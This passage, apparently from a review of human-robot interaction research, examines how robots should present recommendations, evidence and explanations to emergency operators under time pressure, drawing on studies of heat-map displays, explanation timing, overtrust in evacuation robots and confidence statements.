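A robot can also show its recommendation and the evidence together. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022) tested this in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* using augmented reality, in which a headset draws graphics over the wearer's view. Prescriptive guidance shows the recommended move, while descriptive guidance shows the probabilities behind it and leaves the person to plan.

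Their task resembled the computer game Minesweeper. A person and a simulated drone searched a grid of 45 virtual boxes for four mines. The drone could detect mines but only the person could defuse them, and a mine exploded if the person left its box without defusing it. The drone's sensor missed 1 per cent of mines and gave false alarms at 10 per cent of empty boxes.

The planning software, called MARS, produces both kinds of guidance from one probability map:

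1. It gives every square a starting probability of containing a mine.
2. It plans the drone's flight. The drone earns a reward of α × (0.5 − |0.5 − *p*|) for visiting a square with probability *p*, plus a reward for keeping its distance from its teammates. The first part is largest when *p* is 0.5, so the drone favours squares it is least sure about.
3. The drone takes readings, and the software updates the map with Bayes' rule, as the POMDP robot updates its belief.
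4. It plans the person's moves from the new map, with rewards for approaching likely mines and defusing them, and penalties for leaving a mine behind and for taking time.
5. It sends the headset the planned moves up to the next defusing, which appear as arrows and a pin. It also sends the map, which appears as a heat map running from purple for unlikely squares to yellow for likely ones.
6. The person acts, the software adds what they found to the map, and the cycle repeats.

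In step 4, let *p* be the probability of a mine in the person's current square and *q* the probability in the next one. The expected immediate rewards simplify to

move on: *q* − β*p* − *c*

defuse here: β*p* − *c*

where β is the weight the designer gives to a mine and *c* is the cost of taking a turn. Defusing has the higher immediate reward whenever 2β*p* is greater than *q*, although the software also plans for later rewards.

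Arrows don't show how likely a square is to contain a mine. If each square starts with a 4 in 45 chance of a mine, one alarm raises it to 49 per cent, given the sensor's error rates. If the errors in the two readings are independent, a second alarm raises it to 91 per cent, whereas a negative second reading lowers it to 1 per cent. An arrow towards the square looks the same at 49 per cent as at 91. After a negative reading the arrow may suddenly change direction, and a person who sees only arrows can't tell why. The heat map shows the drop in probability as a change in the square's colour.

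Nineteen people aged 18 to 37 each played three rounds: one with arrows, one with the heat map and one with both.

| | Arrows | Heat map | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Average rank for trust (3 is best) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Actions that matched the recommendation | 83% | – | 78% |
| The same, leaving out decisions to defuse | 90% | – | 83% |

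Participants finished significantly faster with the heat map and arrows together than with the heat map alone, and they trusted the arrows alone significantly less than either of the other two options. They also tended to rate the arrows as more taxing, though Tabrez and colleagues had expected arrows to be less stressful because they need less thought. Some participants said they felt forced to follow arrows that kept changing without a reason.

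Every participant used the combined display last, after two rounds of practice, so its speed is hard to interpret. The comparison between the arrows and the heat map is fairer because the order of those two rounds varied. Participants took almost two seconds longer per move with the heat map than with the arrows. Tabrez and colleagues expect a heat map to work less well under time pressure.

The evidence for greater independence is weaker. With the heat map added, people departed from the recommended path somewhat more often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes nevertheless describe the effect as confirmed in a follow-up paper, *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*.

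Independence is also useful only if people reject the bad recommendations. Participants who followed the arrows more closely needed fewer moves when they saw only arrows (a correlation of −0.49), but there was no clear link when they also saw the heat map (−0.11). Tabrez and colleagues take this as a sign that people with the heat map had good reasons for departing from the arrows, but the sample is too small for the difference between the correlations to show that. The team also measured time, moves and compliance but not the number of mines that exploded, so a careless player who finished quickly would have scored well.

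A heat map of a whole warehouse would have far more squares than the one in the game. *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) presents a version of MARS that divides the environment into regions. Luebbers evaluated the planning in simulation.

### Evidence in a faster task

Evidence can help even when people have only seconds to act. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022), 180 people played an online game in which three missiles appeared every four or five seconds. Players had to shoot down those heading for cities and ignore the rest. Each group had one of six displays, three of which the researchers classed as descriptive and three as prescriptive.

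Researchers who compared descriptive and prescriptive displays for missile defense concluded that the descriptive ones helped more, but their labels don't quite match the distinction between showing evidence and recommending an action. They classed numbers showing which missile to shoot first as descriptive, although such numbers are a ranked recommendation. Shapes that separated threats from harmless missiles were classed as prescriptive, although they give an assessment rather than recommend an action.

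Two of the displays allow a clean comparison. One showed evidence, in the form of each missile's predicted path, and the other showed the order in which the software planned to aim. Without automatic aiming, players who saw the missile paths hit 3 percentage points more of the threatening missiles than they had with no help, while those who saw the aiming plan hit 9 points fewer. People can read a predicted path at a glance, unlike a list of 20 facts about a stranger, so how long evidence takes to read may depend more on how the robot presents it than on whether the robot also gives a recommendation.

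### Text, speech, maps and headsets

A long list of pros and cons would work poorly over a radio. As Akgun, Ghafurian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication*, rescue scenes are often too noisy for speech, and messages can arrive late when many people share a frequency. Text avoids the noise but adds to the reader's mental work. However, the leader can reread a written message instead of asking someone to repeat a spoken one.

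Pictures can be faster to read. Daronnat and colleagues cite a 1991 study of vehicle displays in which people responded about three times as fast to icons as to letters and numbers. But a picture has to be familiar to the reader. Kornowicz added written descriptions to his bar charts because people in a pretest had not understood the charts alone.

People also miss marks that change outside their view, as some of the Minesweeper players complained. Luebbers and colleagues proposed an alert in which a pin marks the changed square, the display alternates between the square's old and new colours, and a voice gives the new probability. At the warehouse, a short radio call of "New gas reading, corridor" could direct the leader to the details on a map.

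Keeping a map in view through a headset doesn't make the wearer more aware of danger. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people follow a robot dog's discoveries around a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. Half wore a headset that overlaid the robot's position, its planned path and their own route on the room, with a small map in the corner. The others had the same information on a phone. The researchers stopped the task three times, blanked the display and asked participants what was happening.

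At the first stop, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was in relation to them, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. The headset did not reliably help users understand what the robot was doing or predict where it would go. It also did not help them notice a remote-controlled car crossing their path, an obstacle at head height or a person walking in. Eye tracking suggests this was because much of the attention headset users no longer gave to the map went to the graphics instead of the room.

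A simpler reason for the team leader to prefer a tablet is that they are outside the warehouse and can't see the corridor a headset would draw on. An overlay would be more useful to the firefighters who walk the route, and they most need to notice falling debris.

The volunteers in both headset experiments were about 25 years old on average, and neither team specifically recruited emergency personnel. Qu and colleagues describe a field study in which Quinn and colleagues asked search-and-rescue experts how they would like a headset to show hazards outside their view. The study produced design guidelines but did not measure whether the graphics made the experts more aware of the hazards.

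Akgun and colleagues studied robots that express emotions, a simpler signal for use when other channels fail. In online studies with 112 and 223 people, they identified which emotions suited common rescue situations. They then gave a field robot light patterns to express those emotions and tested the patterns on 151 people who played rescue workers in simulated situations. They report that the signals can help people understand what is happening. A frightened-looking light pattern might make a firefighter beside the robot stop at the corridor door, but it could not convey that the danger is chlorine or that the dock is clear. The leader outside would not see the pattern unless the video link still worked.

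## When to explain, and how much, when time is short

Even a clear explanation can come at a bad time. If the robot explains the dock route while the team leader is on the radio to the ambulance, the leader may miss it, but if the robot waits to be asked, the crew may already be in the corridor. A designer therefore has to decide when the robot should give its reasons and how many seconds it should take.

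### Volunteering reasons or waiting for a question

A robot can explain every recommendation automatically, explain only when the operator asks, or explain when an event suggests the operator needs to know more.

| When the robot explains | At the warehouse | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With every recommendation | "Use the dock. Chlorine in the corridor." | The leader has to read reasons they didn't need |
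| On request | The leader asks, "Why not the corridor?" | The leader doesn't realise there is anything to ask |
| After an event | The robot's two gas sensors start to disagree, and it reports this | The robot doesn't detect the event |

Operators do less work when the robot volunteers information than when they have to ask for it. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) count at least five steps in a request: the operator works out what information is missing, forms a question, sends it, watches for the reply and takes it in. When the robot volunteers the information, the operator needs only the last two steps.

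This saving depends on the robot sending the right information at the right time. An operator who receives constant explanations has to sort the useful ones from the rest. Chiou and colleagues also thought that such an operator might become passive and fail to ask about something the robot hadn't mentioned.

The hardest part of requesting an explanation in an emergency is probably the first step, noticing that something is missing. In the model reconciliation study with a mock search-and-rescue robot, people whose own map showed a better route than the robot's did not ask for an explanation about 40 per cent of the time.

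### A search-and-rescue experiment in Minecraft

Chiou and colleagues compared these approaches using a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Their 60 participants, whose average age was 22, came from Arizona State University and the surrounding community. Each participant watched a robot's video feed, exchanged text messages with the robot, and marked casualties, blocked passages and new openings on a paper floor plan of the building before the collapse.

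This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden researcher played the robot. The robot made no mistakes, but it sometimes had to leave its planned route. Each of the two 20-minute missions had four passages blocked by debris and four new openings the robot could use. The second mission added a wall collapse and casualties the team had to find within ten minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions, with 15 people in each:

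- **Always explain:** the robot explained each departure from its plan without being asked, and answered further questions.
- **Explain if asked:** the robot gave reasons only in reply to a question.
- **Pull prime:** the robot behaved in the same way, but participants had started their training by asking it a question.
- **Never explain:** the robot sent updates on its progress but declined to give reasons.

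In the first condition, "always explain", the robot explained itself only when it departed from the plan. The researchers added the third condition, with extra training, because most people in the pilot tests of "explain if asked" had not asked the robot for anything. The training led participants to ask more questions, but mostly about where the robot was or what it had found. They didn't ask "why" any more often than people in the second condition.

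Chiou and colleagues measured team performance by the share of casualties that participants recorded correctly. They measured shared situation awareness, meaning the understanding the robot and participant had in common, by the share of blockages and openings marked correctly on the map. Neither measure differed significantly across the four conditions (*p* = 0.73 for performance and 0.14 for situation awareness), and neither did trust or workload.

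One comparison did favour volunteered explanations, with more accurate maps in the "always explain" condition than in the "pull prime" condition (*p* = 0.020). But four conditions allow six such comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for this. A simple correction multiplies the *p*-value by six, giving 0.12, which is not significant. Maps in the "always explain" condition were also not significantly better than those of people who received no explanations.

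The abstract makes a stronger claim, that performance and shared situation awareness were "best supported by a moderate level of explanations and the robot pushing information", where pushing means sending information that nobody has requested. This conclusion comes mainly from a regression, a statistical model that predicted each team's scores from its messages and its ratings of trust and workload. The model accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in performance and 15 per cent in map accuracy. Teams that received a moderate number of explanations did best on both measures.

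Using the regression to decide how often a robot should explain has two problems. The researchers counted a message as an explanation only if it answered a "why" question, and counted explanations the robot volunteered as pushed information. They also didn't control how many questions participants asked. Participants may have asked very few because they were inattentive or many because they were lost, so the number of questions could reflect how well the mission was going rather than affect it.

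The results for pushed (unrequested) information are also inconsistent, so the regression doesn't support a general rule that moderate amounts are best. The fitted curve for map accuracy peaks at a moderate amount, but the curve for team performance bends the other way, so predicted performance is highest with either the least or the most pushed information.

The experiment could also have missed a benefit of explanations. Participants in the "always explain" condition happened to have the least Minecraft experience, rating their experience 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.7 in the "explain if asked" condition. The explanations also added little, because participants could often see the debris or the opening on the video feed. The robot was always right and did not ask anyone to accept a recommendation, so its explanations could not help participants reject bad advice.

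The pilot tests may be more useful to a designer than the main results, because if people rarely ask for reasons, a robot that waits for questions will often give none. Fire officers are used to questioning crews by radio and may ask more than students do, but a designer would need to test this before relying on it.

### When an explanation is worth the delay

Whether to volunteer a reason depends on what the operator gains from it and how long it takes. Let *w* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *g* the increase in the operator's chance of rejecting wrong advice, *L* the loss avoided by rejecting it, and *d* the delay. As a rough rule, the explanation is worth giving if

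*w* × *g* × *L* > *d*

Suppose an explanation raises the chance of rejecting wrong advice by 10 percentage points, and following wrong advice would delay the rescue by 30 minutes. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting for the explanation. The last column converts that delay to a message length, assuming the operator reads four words a second.

| How often the advice is wrong | Longest worthwhile delay | Length of message |
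|---|---|---|
| 3 times in 8 | 67 seconds | 270 words |
| 1 time in 5 | 36 seconds | 144 words |
| 1 time in 20 | 9 seconds | 36 words |
| 1 time in 100 | 2 seconds | 7 words |

In the IMPACT experiments, the software's first choice was wrong three times in eight, so by this rule the few extra seconds participants took in the follow-up were worthwhile. They would not be worthwhile with a robot that was wrong once in 100 recommendations, unless the explanation had some other benefit.

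It often would have another benefit, because the rule counts only the wrong advice that an operator learns to reject. Reasons can also persuade an operator to accept good advice. Let *h* be the increase in the chance of accepting right advice and *M* the loss avoided by accepting it. The rule then becomes

*w* × *g* × *L* + (1 − *w*) × *h* × *M* > *d*

For the robot that is wrong once in 100 times, the first part comes to 2 seconds. If explanations also raise acceptance of right advice by 10 percentage points, and each wrongly rejected recommendation wastes 30 minutes, the second part comes to almost three minutes. The main reason for a very reliable robot to explain may therefore be to stop the operator from ignoring it. If the operator already accepts everything, *h* is zero and a long explanation is no longer justified.

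If an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing, *g* is negative, and the explanation costs time and leads to worse decisions.

The rule also treats every second of delay as equally harmful. If the crew needs five minutes to put on suits, the leader can read the robot's reasons in that time without delaying anyone. Chiou and colleagues similarly recommend sending information during quiet periods, because a message that arrives during a busy task adds to the workload. The leader could learn about the gas sensor's weaknesses on the way to the warehouse. But a leader who spends ten seconds reading may not be watching the crew's air supply during that time, and the rule doesn't account for that risk.

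Comparing the delay an explanation causes with the time it might save also leaves out what the operator learns for later decisions. For example, a team leader who discovers that the robot often misses gas near the floor can use that knowledge for the rest of the rescue. And if the possible loss is a life rather than 30 minutes, someone has to decide how much delay would be justified to prevent it.

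The chance that the advice is wrong also varies from case to case. A robot may be wrong once in 100 times overall but once in four times when its sensors disagree. With the same 10-point gain and 30-minute loss, an explanation would be worth 45 seconds when the sensors disagree, but only 2 seconds on average. This favors event-triggered explanations, where the robot normally gives one short reason and adds more when it detects a conflict. But a faulty sensor that conflicts with nothing else won't trigger the longer message.

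### How people use advice under time pressure

Explanations may help less when the operator is in a hurry. Several research teams have tested how time limits affect people's use of advice, mostly with students or members of the public doing simple computer tasks.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

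The system's answers improved accuracy at every time limit, and most at two seconds. It makes sense to depend more on a good adviser after only a glimpse of the evidence, so this isn't necessarily overreliance. But when the system was wrong, participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones. On average, they also did worse with the system's help than the system did alone. Participants couldn't check the system's answer because the photographs had gone by the time they saw it. A team leader whose video feed has frozen would be in much the same position.

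People under time pressure may also check less even when the evidence is still available. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants searched medical X-rays with a highly reliable aid. The aid offset the harm time pressure did to their performance, but they searched less of each image when hurried and using the aid.

Automated advice doesn't always offset the effect of time pressure. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants were right 90.4 per cent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high. The difference came mainly from missed objects rather than false alarms. Participants were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3 per cent) than without one (88.3 per cent).

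None of these aids gave reasons, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested advice that came with an explanation. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by following a set of logical rules. The software recommended a medicine and, as its explanation, named an intermediate symptom that led to that medicine. Some participants received the recommendation and explanation before deciding, some only after making a first choice, and some received no help. Another group received a random mixture of all three.

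In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without time pressure. Under pressure, participants who received the advice first were faster than the other groups but relied more on wrong advice. The researchers didn't find this pattern without time pressure. So showing an explanation beside the recommendation did not prevent overreliance when people were rushed. Asking people for their own choice first is one of several prompts that make them think before accepting advice, but it takes time.

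An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that people can keep working as if rushed after time pressure ends. They gave 159 people alternating five-minute periods with and without a timer. Once participants had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same without the timer. In both experiments, the researchers could use participants' behaviour in the first half to predict who would overrely in the second. A robot might use an operator's record from training to decide when to slow them down, though nobody in these experiments was an emergency worker.

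Better displays still help people in a hurry, but they don't remove the effect of having less time. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has studied this in a task much like IMPACT, in which people choose between two uninhabited vehicles. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. More transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes similar evidence for people who have to do another task at the same time.

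A team leader with a minute to decide has more time than any of these participants had, but also has many other things to deal with. A good explanation would probably still help, though designers shouldn't expect it to make the leader's judgement as good as it would be with time to think.

Extra information can save the operator from working something out, so it doesn't always take longer to use. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reported that people using the vehicle task decided faster and felt a lower workload with a high level of additional information than with a medium level. The additional information improved their decisions only when the software also gave a recommendation. This is another reason to be cautious about showing a hurried operator the evidence alone.

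People may save time by checking the advice less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft's group let participants check the software's advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. When the stakes were high, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice. With a more transparent display, they checked less, and high-stakes decisions no longer took longer than low-stakes ones, but accuracy did not improve. Faster decisions with the same accuracy would be useful in a rescue, but only if the display gives the leader a real substitute for the check. A clear display of readings from a faulty gas sensor, for example, would not replace a second meter.

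### Letting operators choose how much to see

Designers might let the operator choose how much information to see. The operator would see a short recommendation and could open the robot's full reasoning when a case seemed doubtful. Tatasciore and colleagues call this adaptable transparency. They expected people to study the details more carefully if they had chosen to see them.

They tested the idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. On each mission, software recommended one of two vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The recommendation was right 80 per cent of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. The fuller one added bar graphs showing how the software had adjusted each vehicle's scores for conditions such as rain. When the software overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect,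 participants could find the error in the graphs.

Participants completed 50 missions with each display and 50 in which they could choose the display. The table shows what they did when they could choose.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| People who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

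The fuller display appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen, but most people still used it on fewer than half of their missions. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed display did, and in the first experiment it increased their workload. Like asking a question, opening the details requires the operator to notice a need for them, which may explain why people often left them closed.

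Participants in the first experiment chose the fuller display more often for missions they considered difficult. They opened the details in 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference, even though a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. This pattern could be dangerous in a rescue. A leader may think the choice between a short, clear corridor and a longer route is easy, and so not open the message that mentions chlorine. A robot should show serious hazards without requiring the operator to open an optional panel.

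Letting people request information as they need it may still be better than making them read everything. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues (2020), in which some participants could request information and others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose asked for the information on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than the others and were about as accurate.

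The fuller display did not clearly improve overall accuracy in either 2025 experiment, even when participants had to use it. By the last third of the second experiment, however, people using it were better at telling right advice from wrong than people using the basic display. They may have needed practice to read the graphs. A team leader would also benefit from learning a robot's display before an emergency.

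Because these results were weaker than their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined all six of their experiments that compared fixed displays. Overall, fuller displays helped people use the advice more accurately, decide faster and feel less burdened. Accuracy improved because people accepted more correct advice. They did not become significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

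In the IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, fuller displays did help people reject wrong advice. Those participants already had the fact that made the advice wrong, whereas participants in the Australian task had to find an error in the software's calculations within 30 seconds, which may be harder. The Australian software was also wrong less often, so participants had less reason to look for errors.

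The two versions of the rule can give the same explanation different values. In the first 2025 experiment, the fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 88 to 92 per cent but did not increase rejection of wrong advice. If the robot is right 80 per cent of the time and ignoring good advice loses 30 minutes, the fuller rule gives a value of 0.8 × 0.04 × 30 minutes, or about 58 seconds. The version that counts only wrong advice would give zero.

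### Reasons that persuade people who cannot check them

An explanation that makes people more likely to accept advice is useful only if the advice is good. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues showed in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) how easily a reason can persuade people who have no way to check it. They recruited members of the public online to move through a simulated office. A robot led each participant to a meeting room by an obviously poor route that included a figure of eight around some desks. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another.

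The first experiment compared four messages, each given to about 60 people. The group without a message came from the researchers' earlier work in the same simulation.

| The robot's message | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| Asks the person to follow | 22% |
| Adds "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Adds "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Adds "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

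Only the last two messages brought a statistically significant increase over no message. Nayyar and colleagues write in their abstract that even uninformative explanations made people more likely to follow the robot, but the increase for "because I am a robot" was not statistically significant, as they acknowledge in their conclusion.

The most persuasive reason was also misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. Participants couldn't know this, and their only evidence about the robot's guidance was the poor route it had just taken. The experiment measured compliance rather than good decisions, since neither exit was better.

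A second experiment, with 116 people in the analysis, compared the message about the closest exit with one that added about 50 words on the emergency, the robot's knowledge of the exits and its use of a camera to find an unblocked exit. The longer message persuaded no more people (39 per cent followed, against 42 per cent for the short message), and people who received it took 7.5 seconds longer to get out. That delay was considerable, because most groups in the first experiment had needed only a little over 30 seconds to evacuate.

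Unlike these evacuees, a fire officer might know the building or could radio someone at the other exit. But the longer message might not help an officer either, because it described the robot's abilities and gave no evidence about the two routes. At the warehouse, "I have a gas sensor and a map of the building" would take about as long to read as "Chlorine halfway along the corridor, measured six minutes ago", but only the second gives the leader something to check.

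## Getting the operator to accept good advice and reject bad advice

People may follow a robot in an emergency even when they have just watched it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide each of 26 people to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. When the researchers staged a fire a few minutes later, with artificial smoke and an alarm, all 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit.

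Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes another Wizard of Oz study, in which the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it navigated badly, it took people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one. Participants then shut the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. When they opened the door, they saw smoke in the hallway and the robot, now lit up in red, with white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

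The researchers tried more obvious failures on another 16 volunteers. With some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down. With others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 people in the main experiment and the follow-ups, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have followed it too. Most of the people sent to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, but some of them stayed with the robot instead of going in.

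### Why people followed the robot

Robinette's team had expected people to ignore a robot that had got lost. They suggest the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) similarly suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility for the decision to the robot. If either explanation is right, overreliance could be worse in a real fire, where the danger and the time pressure are greater.

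Other explanations are less worrying. Participants may have followed the robot out of politeness to the researchers, or because they didn't believe the fire was real. Someone who thinks the smoke is harmless sees no risk in going where the robot points, even if that is a dark room. The hallway to the marked exit was also full of smoke, so the back exit may have looked like the sensible choice whatever the robot had done earlier.

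*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines trust as a belief that the other party will reduce a risk one has chosen to take. By this definition, people who follow a robot because they see no alternative or give in to social pressure aren't showing trust, though an observer could easily mistake their behavior for it. The experiment recorded where people went, and that isn't enough to tell whether they trusted the robot.

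People have behaved quite differently in simulations. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants in earlier simulated evacuations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In Nayyar and colleagues' simulated office, 78 per cent of people followed the crowd instead of a robot that had led them on a poor route and gave no message. That result is hard to compare with the staged fire, where nobody ran the other way. Wagner's group wrote in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and the robot's resemblance to a person were still speculative.

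### From evacuees to trained operators

An evacuee cannot control the robot and must choose between its directions and their own intuition while in physical danger. Wagner and colleagues therefore think an evacuee's trust differs significantly from an operator's. They cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which operators could interrupt a robot that was driving itself, and trusted it less when it performed badly. The team leader at the warehouse can likewise stop the robot, ask it a question or ignore it, and is not exposed to the smoke.

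Distance may also help the leader resist bad advice. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the same room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video from another room. A leader with a tablet outside the building, like the people who saw the video, may find it easier to refuse than a firefighter next to the robot in a smoky corridor. The firefighter is more like the evacuees, and may follow the robot's pointing arm without considering whether the robot has been right so far.

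Seeing a robot fail doesn't reliably stop people from following it, so designers probably shouldn't count on operators to remember its mistakes. People can reject advice only if they have another option in mind, so the robot should probably name the main alternative, as in "Use the dock, not the corridor."

The gap between the staged fire and the simulations also matters for research on operators, which is mostly done at a desk. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results predict behaviour in a real emergency, when people tend to be tense, inattentive and easily influenced. Training should reduce these tendencies in fire officers, but an experiment with relaxed students could still underestimate how often a tired officer accepts bad advice.

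### Complacency and access to reasons

Operators may also accept bad advice because they have stopped checking a system that is usually right, which researchers call complacency. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether access to the software's reasons prevents complacency. Participants did the convoy task from the comparison of SAT displays, supervising three vehicles in a simulated environment and watching the vehicles' cameras for targets. When the map showed a possible problem ahead, software suggested another route, and the participant accepted the change or kept to the original route.

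Wright and colleagues showed one group the suggestion alone, another the suggestion with a reason, and a third the suggestion with a reason and the age of the information behind it. They counted the wrong suggestions people accepted and the right ones they rejected, and timed each decision. They also measured trust, workload, situation awareness and the number of targets people spotted.

They ran the whole comparison twice, with a different map each time:

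| | What the map showed | Effect of the software's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Possible problems on the current route only | A reason reduced complacency, but adding the information's age brought it back |
| Second experiment | Possible problems on both routes | Little effect on complacency |

In the first experiment, participants could see what was wrong with their own route but nothing about the detour, so the software's reason was much of the evidence they had for judging the detour. Participants in the second experiment could compare the routes themselves, and the reason added little.

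The team leader at the warehouse usually knows more about the corridor, which was the original plan, than about the dock, so an explanation from the robot should help. But the robot could also put its gas readings for both routes on the leader's map. This might help as much as an explanation, and it would let the leader notice a gap, such as a stretch of the dock with no reading.

In the first experiment, people who saw how old the information was also performed worse, and their trust matched the software's reliability less well. Wright and colleagues suggest that knowing more about the surroundings can offset such effects. They base this on a comparison between two separate experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

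With the fuller map, differences between participants mattered more than whether they could see the reasons for the robot's advice. The researchers had measured each participant's spatial ability, working memory, control of attention and general tendency towards complacency. A display that works for the average student may therefore fail for some operators, so a rescue service would need to test it on the people who will use it.

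### Transparency against confidence

A robot can state how likely its advice is to be right instead of explaining the advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared the two approaches. The researchers gave 131 students, with an average age of 20, up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time.

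Each student used a basic display for half of the missions and, for the other half, a fuller one that showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores. About half of the students also learned whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers had told them, accurately, that these words meant 90 and 60 per cent. The last column of the table follows from the formula for correct decisions.

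| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Fuller | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Fuller, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 87% |

The fuller display improved decisions by about five points without confidence statements and three points with them. All of the gain came from operators accepting correct advice more often. The confidence statements made no significant difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

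Students did pay attention to the software's confidence, as the results for each level show:

| | Highly confident | Somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 88% | 82% |
| Correct decisions if they had accepted everything | 90% | 60% |

Participants rejected more of the software's advice, both right and wrong, when the software was only somewhat confident, and accepted more of both when it was highly confident. The two confidence levels came up equally often, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low-confidence warning would prompt people to look for the error in the fuller display. Even if it did, participants got no better at telling right advice from wrong.

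Students also had little to gain from the confidence statements. In practice rounds without the software, they chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. If they had accepted all of the highly confident advice and made their own choice on the other missions, they would have been right about 87 per cent of the time. That is better than students did with the basic display and confidence statements, but no better than they did with the fuller display and no confidence statements.

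### When confidence statements help

Other researchers have found that showing the software's confidence clearly helps. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Some pilots saw the software's confidence for each case, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw its confidence followed less of its wrong advice.

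The difference probably comes from how often the low-confidence advice was right. In the pilots' experiment it was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot who always did the opposite would usually be correct. Some pilots reported using that strategy. In the students' experiment the low-confidence advice was right 60 per cent of the time. The table shows how simple strategies would do with each system if both levels of confidence came up equally often and there were only two options.

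| | Pilots' software | Students' software |
|---|---|---|
| Right when highly confident | 89% | 90% |
| Right when less confident | 25% | 60% |
| Accept everything | 57% correct | 75% correct |
| Reject all low-confidence advice | 82% correct | 65% correct |

The same strategy greatly improves decisions with the pilots' software but makes them worse with the students' software. An operator therefore needs to know what "low confidence" means in practice. If the warehouse robot has low confidence in the dock but the dock is still the better option, the leader should look for more evidence before switching to the corridor.

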